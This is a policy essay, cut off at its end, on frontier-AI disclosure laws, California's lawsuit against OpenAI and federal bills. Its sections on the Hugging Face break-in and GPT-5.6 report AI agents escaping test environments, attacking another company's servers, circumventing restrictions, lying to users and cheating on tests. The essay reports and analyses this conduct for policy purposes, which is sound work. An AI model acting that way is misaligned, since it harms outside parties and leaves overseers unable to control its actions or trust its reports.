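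In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, says the extra staff and monitoring that OpenAI's request would require could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, though the protections might still be necessary. His concern is a good reason to limit expensive monitoring duties to large developers, but a weak one for exempting anyone from reporting. Telling the state that an agent broke into someone else's computer takes little effort, and the computer's owner is no safer when the developer is small.

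### From subpoena to lawsuit

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation of the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI for information at the end of September. The office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The subpoena covered other cybersecurity incidents as well as the July attack, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards.

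On 16 November the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law, section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

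The caption doesn't mention SB 53, and International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes only those two claims. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, which is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, not SB 53. The lawsuit therefore doesn't directly seek SB 53's penalty. SB 53 could still be part of the argument, because the state can use a breach of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful".

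The published framework's role in the case is also unclear. In the opening paragraphs, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it doesn't name the Preparedness Framework or the Frontier Governance Framework there. Internal policies may contain promises that the company never published.

The state's first claim is partly about deception. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while it missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The second claim, for nuisance, is that the testing itself endangered the public and that the potential harm outweighs any social value of the unsafe tests. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any false statement, so it could succeed even if the state fails to prove deception.

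The state also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts reported losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered the subpoenas mainly with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. If the figure is right, the state learned more about loss of control from one investigation than SB 53 had required OpenAI to report.

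OpenAI has not denied that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected to the lawsuit, saying that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also said the company had published technical and independent reports, had strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI misled anyone, broke the law or created a nuisance.

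Pusateri's point has some merit as an argument about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days of OpenAI's disclosure. But it doesn't rebut the allegation of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public and what its staff knew.

Four private organisations also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). SB 53 gives such groups no right to sue over a developer's failure to follow its framework, but the Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask for an injunction if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The groups may struggle to prove such a loss.

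### What makes a commitment enforceable

The Unfair Competition Law covers promises that SB 53 may not. The state can sue over a misleading statement in a blog post, an interview or a product page without showing that the statement was in a framework or concerned a risk of 50 deaths. A court can also order the company to change its conduct. In this case the state wants OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

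The $2,500 penalty looks trivial, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each violation and counted the individual communications:

$302 million ÷ $1,250 ≈ 242,000 violations

A judge might count far fewer in a case about a handful of safety statements.

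Either law is easier to enforce against precise statements. Courts often treat a vague boast about safety as sales talk that no reasonable person would rely on. If a developer claims that staff watch every test of a dangerous model in real time, the state can check the claim against the staff rota and monitoring logs.

This comparison is possible only if the logs exist. SB 53's record-keeping rule covers only redacted material, so developers have no general duty to keep test results, monitoring alerts or records of who approved a release. A developer that never recorded its reasons for skipping a safeguard may be harder to catch than one that did. Requiring developers to keep these records and hand them over in an investigation would make every other check more effective, including the Illinois audits. Large developers probably have most of this data already, so the extra cost should be small.

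Governments can also bargain for commitments. In October 2025, California Attorney General Bonta's office secured concessions from OpenAI during its corporate restructuring, including a commitment that "safety will be prioritized", according to the office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office had leverage because OpenAI began as a charity and the attorney general supervises charitable assets. It has no comparable leverage over developers that began as businesses, so for most companies the state has to rely on what they publish and what it can prove.

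## What disclosure can tell policymakers

An attorney general can use a framework to show that a developer broke a promise. Legislators want the documents to help them decide whether the law should demand more than disclosure. Helping with that decision was the third and most ambitious of Anthropic's reasons for requiring the documents.

If legislators act early, they may build rules around tests and dangers that soon look out of date, and a law is hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised themselves around it. If they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international review of AI safety research led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review warns that if AI abilities suddenly leap ahead, a government that waited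 may no longer be able to reduce the risk at all.

A disclosure law partly solves this problem, because it costs companies fairly little and produces evidence while the legislature is still deciding. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as an attempt to do this. The approach can work only if the documents address the questions legislators face and are accurate enough to change how legislators answer them.

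### Five questions for a legislator

| Question | What a framework offers | What a system card offers | What else a legislator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are dangerous abilities arriving? | The level of ability that would worry the developer | Test results for each released model | Facts about unreleased models |
| Do safeguards work? | A list of promised safeguards | Results of attacks before release | Attacks and failures after release |
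| Do companies keep their word? | The promise | The company's own account of what it did | Audits, employees' reports, investigations |
| Do some developers lag behind? | Differences in what companies promise | Differences in results, where the tests match | Facts about developers outside the law |
| Would a new rule help? | Signs of what companies can already afford to do | Very little | Trials of the rule, or experience elsewhere |

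System cards are most useful for the first question. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote in its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need level 3 protections. Three months later, it applied them to Claude Opus 4. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its early warning for cyberattacks. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these statements that the evidence of weapons and loss-of-control risks had grown since their March draft.

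That conclusion is safer as a claim about test results than about danger, because the companies use similar kinds of test and may all be making the same mistake. One of the report's examples is that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but novices in that summer's laboratory trial got much less help from leading models than such a score suggests.

Even so, Senator Scott Wiener quoted the conclusion in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), when he announced the amendments that added disclosure duties to SB 53. Voluntary system cards therefore helped bring about the law that made them compulsory. This is the clearest case so far of a legislator using the cards as Anthropic had hoped, although the result was a duty to disclose more rather than a duty to act.

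A system card shows how well a model's safeguards held up in the weeks before release against attackers the developer chose. Later attackers may do better, and the developer may loosen the safeguards.

Neither document can show whether a company keeps its commitments. A careful reader might notice that a system card omits a test the framework promised, but a dishonest company could publish a card that matches its framework perfectly. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025), Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework".

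Disclosures are hard to compare across developers because a company that publishes less can appear safer. *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi's review of OpenAI's card for that model, found that the card lacked many things Anthropic includes in its own. A legislator who counted worrying findings might then conclude that Anthropic's models were more dangerous. Missing information is also ambiguous. Transformer points out that in the weeks between the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's publication of test results, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested the model for safety at all.

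Legislators most need to know whether a legal requirement would do enough good to justify its burdens, and frameworks and system cards contain little information about this. Suppose the cards show that several models help novices with dangerous biology. A legislator considering compulsory filters would still need to know how much harm the filters would prevent, how often they would obstruct real biologists, and whether attackers would switch to a model the law doesn't cover. Frameworks help a little with estimating cost, since a fourth company can probably afford a measure that three already use.

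Differences between state laws will provide limited evidence of the laws' effects. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and California won't, but the same large companies operate in both states. Researchers will be able to compare developers before and after the audits begin, but they won't have a comparable group of unaudited developers.

### How accurate the reports must be

A hypothetical example shows when reports would change a decision. Suppose a legislature believes there is a 20% chance that frontier models pose a serious risk that regulation would prevent. Needless regulation does 10 units of harm, and leaving a serious risk unregulated does 100. For simplicity, needed regulation does no harm.

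Without disclosure, the legislature has two options:

Regulate: 80% × 10 = 8

Don't regulate: 20% × 100 = 20

It should regulate, at an expected cost of 8, even though it thinks the risk is probably not serious.

Now suppose that developers' reports raise an alarm in 70% of the cases where the risk is serious, and also in 20% of the cases where it isn't. If the legislature regulates only after an alarm, its expected cost is:

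Missed risks: 20% × 30% × 100 = 6

False alarms: 80% × 20% × 10 = 1.6

Total: 7.6

| Serious cases the reports catch | Cost of missed risks | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| 68% | 6.4 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 70% | 6 | 1.6 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Reports that catch 90% of serious cases cut the expected loss by more than half. If they catch fewer than 68%, the legislature does better to regulate regardless of what they contain, so the reports don't affect its decision. Reports can also do harm if legislators trust them too much. A legislature that thought its reports caught 90% of serious cases when they caught only 50% would wait for a warning before regulating and face an expected loss of 11.6, which is worse than having no reports.

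A more sceptical legislator might put the chance of serious risk at 5%. Without reports, this legislator would not regulate, because the expected cost of doing nothing is only 5, compared with 9.5 for regulating. Using the reports that catch 70% of serious cases lowers the cost to 3.4:

(5% × 30% × 100) + (95% × 20% × 10) = 1.5 + 1.9 = 3.4

The two legislators disagreed before, but now both should regulate after an alarm and hold off without one. This is close to what Anthropic hoped for, since it proposed the documents partly because people disagree about the size of the risk. But the legislators would disagree again if the reports caught only 60% of serious cases, because the worried one would regulate with or without an alarm and the sceptic would still wait for one.

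The example omits the cost of delay. For the worried legislator, the 70% reports save only 0.4, and a small chance that the harm arrives before the reports would wipe that out. A 3% chance is enough:

20% × 70% × 3% × 100 ≈ 0.4

The 70% is included because waiting for reports makes things worse only in the cases the reports would have caught. A legislature could avoid that harm by regulating first and repealing the rules if the reports stayed reassuring, but laws are hard to remove, which is the other half of the dilemma.

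The example also treats the catch rate as fixed, although developers partly control it. Once they know an alarm leads to regulation, they have a reason to choose easier tests or describe the results more gently. The catch rate could therefore fall when legislators start to rely on it. Nobody has measured the rate for real system cards, and the testing errors described earlier give little reason to assume it is close to 90%.

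Disclosure also has benefits that don't depend on passing a new law or changing legislators' minds. Transformer argues that if a company learns its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials need to know immediately so they can prepare.

### The case for "trust but verify"

Governor Newsom asked for the California Report in September 2024, after he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani and colleagues recommend a "trust but verify" approach. Developers know the most about their own models, so policymakers should draw on that knowledge, but independent people should check what the developers say. They base much of their argument on the history of other industries.

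Tobacco is the harshest comparison. In the 1950s, outside researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed it. In public, the companies emphasised doubt and funded organisations that called for more studies. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous".

Energy companies behaved similarly on climate change. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned of melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

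The report uses the early internet to show the consequences of missing a chance to act. The network's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. Officials prosecuted Morris but left the underlying weaknesses in place, and these became much harder to fix once the internet became commercial.

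Seat belts are one of the report's more encouraging examples. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the US government required belts in new cars from 1968, despite the industry's opposition. Belts have saved thousands of lives a year without making cars less useful.

The tobacco and energy cases are good reasons to make companies disclose their internal research. They are weaker evidence that disclosure leads to action, because the public evidence against smoking was already strong more than a decade before the first warning label, and tobacco companies lobbied successfully to keep that label weak. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency alone is insufficient and warn of "transparency washing", in which disclosure takes the place of real improvement. They also say they aren't suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco industry's motives.

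The choice of cases is a problem, however, because in each one either the danger turned out to be real or the rule turned out to be a good one. The report doesn't examine a technology whose feared harms never arrived, or a precaution that proved pointless. Its history therefore helps to estimate the 100 in the worked example but is almost no help in estimating the 10. The internet case also supports caution about early rules, since a bad one can be as hard to remove as a bad early design. With seat belts, officials already knew that the remedy worked, which legislators don't know about most AI safeguards.

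California then enacted SB 53, which relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. The law protects some whistleblowers but does not require audits or any other outside assessment. The California Report had also recommended legal protection for independent researchers, because companies' terms of service often let them ban people who probe their models for flaws, but SB 53 does not include it.

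Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who support the law, wrote in November 2026 that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two are basic parts of verification, so by its supporters' account the approach was unfinished more than a year after the governor signed the law.

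### When a demand for evidence becomes a delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to how politicians and companies use the word "evidence". They argue that industries have often called for more research to delay regulation. To illustrate this, they print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and invite the reader to guess which is about AI. The quotations come from 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco, a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047.

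The resemblance is striking, but it doesn't prove much, because people who ask for more evidence in good faith use the same words and are sometimes right. The paper's argument about where evidence comes from is more convincing because it applies even if everyone is sincere.

Companies choose what outsiders learn. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Rare disasters also don't appear in the data until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. A legislature that waits for proof before acting may therefore be waiting for evidence that companies have good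 reasons not to create.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules from process regulation, which governs how developers work and includes disclosure duties. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules immediately. They list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, from registering models to reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a national AI institute. California has since adopted versions of several others through SB 53.

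One measure on the list, which none of the seven jurisdictions examined had, would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. At present, a company that records fewer dangers gives a future opponent in court less evidence to use. If courts could hold sparse records against a company, recording less would also carry legal risk.

Casper and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that the measures are burdensome. They answer that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding of them, which is a good answer for those developers but less so for smaller ones that have promised nothing. The second is that disclosure is the first step towards heavier regulation. They reply that if the information persuades legislators to do more, evidence-based policy is working as it should. This seems right, and it also explains why a company might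 resist disclosure even when the paperwork takes little work.

The paper strongly supports passing a disclosure law, but it also gives reason to worry about what may happen afterwards, since opponents of substantive rules can always ask for another year of system cards. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a concrete plan for how officials will analyse the disclosures and base decisions on them. SB 53 doesn't specify which findings would justify a stronger law, so Californians who disagree now about the risk can go on disagreeing about whether the evidence is sufficient.

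Casper and colleagues are particularly critical of a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. They report that five of its seventeen authors had AI business ties that the article didn't disclose. But its first author, Rishi Bommasani, and two of those five later worked on the California Report, which supports requiring companies to publish information about their systems, so at least these three weren't asking for evidence only to delay policy.

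### Evidence from a pollution register

The Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of industrial pollution in the United States, shows what can happen after a disclosure law passes. Congress created it in 1986 in response to a deadly chemical leak in Bhopal, India, as EPA's *1999 Toxics Release Inventory* explains. Every year, plants must report how much of each listed chemical they release. According to EPA's *Toxic release inventory (TRI), 1990. Data file*, a senior official at each plant certifies that the report is complete and accurate. Developers would similarly certify their compliance under Anthropic's proposals.

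The first national results came out in April 1989, when the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that plants had released 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987 (EPA, 1989).

The United States already had a law on toxic air pollution, but it had barely worked. *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) reports that between 1970 and 1990 the EPA listed only eight hazardous substances or groups of substances and issued rules for seven. One reason was that many observers thought these emissions mainly affected workers inside the plants. The inventory showed how widespread the emissions were and increased public pressure to regulate them. In 1990 Congress rewrote the law to cover 189 pollutants, with deadlines. EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* cites the figure of 2.7 billion pounds to explain why.

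Before the new law passed, EPA also used the data to negotiate 80% cuts in toxic air emissions from the 40 worst plants, according to its *1988 Toxic Release Inventory National Report Available*.

The Toxics Release Inventory is probably the best historical support for Anthropic's claim that disclosure can help legislators decide on further regulation. Less than two years after the inventory's first totals came out, Congress ordered the EPA to set binding limits, with the last due within ten years. But Congress was rewriting the whole Clean Air Act, partly to deal with acid rain, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to the inventory.

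The inventory also left some questions open. The old law required an "ample margin of safety", and some environmental groups took this to mean zero emissions of cancer-causing chemicals, a standard that would have closed major industries. More data on emissions could not resolve that dispute. Congress avoided it by basing the first round of limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. The totals also did not show how many people the pollution killed. The EPA's summary gives one estimate of 1,000 to 3,000 cancer deaths a year and another of 300 to 1,500, and Congress acted without knowing which was closer.

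Certified reports weren't always reliable either. Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reported emissions with readings from EPA pollution monitors. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions in the air. Ordinary limits on other pollutants also made plants cleaner during these years, so even the real reductions were not all due to disclosure.

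Frontier AI documents lack two of the inventory's advantages. Every plant reported in pounds, so anyone could rank the plants or put the total in a headline. System cards have no common unit, and a count of the models past each danger threshold would mean little while each company defines its own thresholds. The EPA also had monitors outside the factory fence, and no public agency has an equivalent for models that run inside a company. If legislators want the same effect, they could start by requiring every large developer to report a few simple figures in the same way, such as how many tasks its agents attempted and how many times they got past a restriction.

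### What OpenAI had published before the break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lets policymakers compare a developer's documents with what its models then did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, a week before Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and OpenAI had published a preview version in late June.

Two of the card's main findings are relevant to the attack. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by doing things the user hadn't asked for, though OpenAI added that "absolute rates remain low". OpenAI also described the models as meaningfully more capable in cybersecurity but "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

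Some of the evidence for the first finding came from what OpenAI calls deployment simulation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that researchers take real conversations between users and an earlier model and have the new model write the replies. This shows how a model behaves with ordinary requests, whereas many tests use prompts experts designed to cause trouble. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was sometimes "overly agentic in circumventing restrictions" and sometimes lied to users. METR had also reported that the model frequently cheated on tests.

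A careful reader in early July could therefore have known that OpenAI's models were getting better at hacking and more inclined to ignore limits. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, also named the risk that an internal model might get round the company's oversight. These documents warned of the kind of behaviour seen at Hugging Face.

The disclosures gave much less warning of the Hugging Face incident itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main cause was a highly capable research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards. Developers don't normally publish system cards for models meant only for research.

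OpenAI also had newer and more specific evidence than it had published. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months beforehand. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. The public learned this from OpenAI's technical report on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack.

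The attack doesn't show that the card was false, because the statement about hardened targets concerned two models that OpenAI was about to release, and the attack mainly involved a different one. But a policymaker who took the statement to mean that OpenAI had no models able to break into another company's servers would have been badly misled. The policymaker needed information about everything the company was running, not only the product the card described.

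The phrase "absolute rates remain low" is also less reassuring than it sounds. If a model breaks a restriction in one of every 10,000 tasks, a company that runs a million tasks would expect about 100 violations, and a single one may be enough for a break-in. To make use of a rate, policymakers also need the number of tasks and some idea of how bad the worst violations were.

It is also easy to pick out the right warning after an incident. A system card can contain dozens of worrying findings, most of which lead to nothing, and a legislator in early July had no obvious reason to act on this one. One case can't show how often cards give useful warning. A fair estimate would also have to count similar findings that no incident followed, and incidents that no card gave any sign of.

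In this case, a confidential report on the escapes from test environments in the weeks before the attack would have been more useful to officials than another chapter on the released models. OpenAI may have mentioned the escapes in its regular summaries to California on internal use, but those summaries are secret, and the law didn't clearly require a separate report. Even a strict duty to report escapes would have covered only those OpenAI noticed, and by its own account it missed some of the signs.

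## From disclosure to binding duties

Anthropic called its July 2025 proposal an interim step, and by June 2026 it had decided that stronger measures were needed. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments need legal authority to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic's main stated reason for the change is that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity software vulnerabilities that year, including some in every major operating system and browser. A few years earlier, AI models could barely write code. The company expects this progress to continue.

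Anthropic's stated reason is a gain in capability, which it discovered by using its own model, without needing anyone's system card. Outsiders needed Anthropic to publish the result, so disclosure helped put the evidence in front of legislators.

The result doesn't show that disclosure failed, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release even though no law required it to. The case for a binding rule depends on whether another developer would be as careful with a similar model. OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, though no known catastrophe followed.

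Anthropic had other reasons to speak up in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply chain risk, and watching Congress negotiate over state AI laws. Those interests may explain the proposal's timing, but its merits depend on its contents.

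### Risk reports, evaluators and security

The first new duty is to produce a risk report at least every six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, the report would cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, plus any "substantially riskier" model it uses in-house. For each of the four risk categories, the developer would explain who might cause harm, what its models could contribute to that harm, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains.

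Anthropic adds a demanding test of honesty, under which someone who reads only the public report should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who has all the developer's information. An evaluator with access to both could check this directly.

The report might still not have revealed the danger at OpenAI in July. OpenAI could have argued that the research model behind the Hugging Face attack wasn't substantially riskier than GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was about to sell. The research model's reduced safeguards are a good reason to reject that argument. Even an honest six-monthly report could have arrived too late, because the warning signs appeared only about two months before the attack.

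Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted reports, use the most capable models and put questions to staff. It would then publish a review that covers:

- whether the risk report contains enough information;
- whether its analysis is rigorous;
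- whether the redactions were appropriate, and how much they matter;
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially about the level of risk.

Evaluators would have to protect confidential information, but developers generally could not restrict what else evaluators published. This would fix the weakness in METR's contract for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions drawn from private information.

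The security duty covers model weights, training systems, partners' access and the company's internal development processes. Developers would have to test their defences regularly and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found and whether they had fixed them. They would also have to monitor for attempts to distil their models without permission. Security would have to be "scaled to the consequences of compromise", a standard as open to dispute as a promise of "appropriate" security.

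Anthropic's incident rule has a larger gap. It would require developers to report any theft of model weights, even if nobody was hurt, which improves on California's rule. But like California's rule, it would require them to report a loss of control only if someone died or suffered bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack a month later probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground.

The second half of the framework concerns society's defences. Among other things, companies that make DNA to order would have to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and operators of critical infrastructure would have to install software fixes by set deadlines. These measures would help even if an attacker used a model from a developer the law didn't cover.

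### When an agency could block a model

Anthropic offers the power to block as a set of options, and says legislators could begin with a lighter version. In the fullest one, an agency could act on any of four grounds:

1. The developer didn't complete and publish a required system card, risk report or evaluation.
2. The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator didn't get enough time or access.
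4. The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's review found that its models, with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use.

Unlike the 2025 proposal, this would let the government act against a developer that accurately reported a serious danger and released the model anyway, using the developer's own report as grounds.

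This gives developers a new reason to write reassuring reports, because they could lose a product over a candid one. The evaluator is supposed to counter that temptation. If the evaluator is weak, binding powers could make the published documents less informative than they are now.

Anthropic suggests several ways to restrain the agency. The agency might have to ask a court for each remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could challenge its decisions quickly in court.

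One of the suggested limits goes too far. The agency could act only on the four grounds and "may not pursue remedies based on its own assessment of risk". If government scientists found that a model can design a dangerous virus, but the developer and its evaluator both said the risk was low, the agency could do nothing as long as the paperwork was in order and the evaluator had proper access. Court review could guard against errors in the agency's science without stopping it from acting on sound findings.

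The scheme lets the government block a model's release but doesn't require developers to get a licence. A developer can therefore release a model with ambiguous test results unless the government can make a case against it, whereas a licensing system would keep that model off the market until the government approved it. Since many tests of dangerous abilities are ambiguous, the choice between these systems may matter more than the size of the fines.

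### OpenAI, the attorneys general and the White House accord

OpenAI changed its position after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, a month after the attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Reuters reported that on 9 September the company also called for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI's August request would cover what an unreleased model does to other people's computers, which Anthropic's framework mostly leaves out. But OpenAI made the request only ten days before California's legislature ended its session for the year, which left almost no time to pass an amendment. The company was also facing an inquiry in California, so it had reason to look cooperative.

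Attorney General Rob Bonta and colleagues from both parties gave similar reasons in a late-summer letter urging Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers immediately. The California Department of Justice says they were responding to reports of serious cyber incidents at several AI companies and to insiders' warnings that the pace of development was becoming more dangerous. Its account of the letter doesn't mention frameworks or system cards. The companies' own statements about the incidents were a form of disclosure, but SB 53 hadn't required them.

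The White House preferred voluntary measures. On 2 June, President Trump issued an executive order asking developers for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. On 29 September, he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

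The accord goes further than SB 53 in one respect, by asking signatories to appoint an external auditor. But like the Seoul commitments, it carries no penalty for noncompliance. A signatory might still face a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law if it falsely told the public it had appointed an auditor, but probably not if it openly abandoned the accord.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July after seven weeks of comments on their June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of developer. Developers in the lowest tier must publish transparency reports and disclose incidents. Those in the middle tier must also publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. Those in the highest tier must also retain a licensed "independent verification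 organization", which can inspect the developer's unredacted records at any time.

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the heaviest duties | Developers that use over 10²⁵ FLOP and have over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | Developers that use over 10²⁶ operations and have over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
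| Who can find that a model is too dangerous | The developer or its evaluator | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Danger that justifies action | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A "present or impending" catastrophic risk |
| What the government can stop | Further releases; in extreme cases, use of existing models | Development, release or internal use |
| Limits on an order | Options include court approval and fast appeals | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one; renewal needs a fresh finding |
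| Penalties | Rise with global revenue and repeated violations | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| State laws | Stay in force unless the federal law is at least as strong | States can't add duties on the same subjects |

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would fix several faults in California's law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so developers could no longer comply by writing a vague sentence under each heading. Penalties would accumulate daily. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not it injures anyone, which should cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

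The standard for the verifiers is much harder to apply. They would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as the probability of catastrophe is below:

$20 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 2%

A verifier who estimated the probability at 1% would accept the safeguards while one who estimated 3% would not, and no existing test can measure that difference. Many people would also consider a 2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster far too high, especially if the victims were not the people who benefited.

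The bill's thresholds also have problems. The Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them, even though better training methods are making it possible to build capable models with less computation. A developer must pass both a revenue test and a spending test to leave the lowest tier, so a company that spent $20 billion on research but had no revenue would stay there.

*What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, collects favourable reactions to the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to remain until their federal replacements were ready. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks, so the public could lose existing protections if the bill displaced state duties immediately.

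The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies another serious omission. The bill dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, which covered the whole AI industry. Employees could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel, but the bill would not protect them if their employer then fired them.

The attack on Hugging Face gave the sponsors a new argument. At the launch, Representative Erin Houchin said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The attack can't have prompted the bill, because the June draft already required outside audits every six months and set fines of up to $1 million a day, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The introduced version made the ordinary audits less frequent.

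### What Congress may do next

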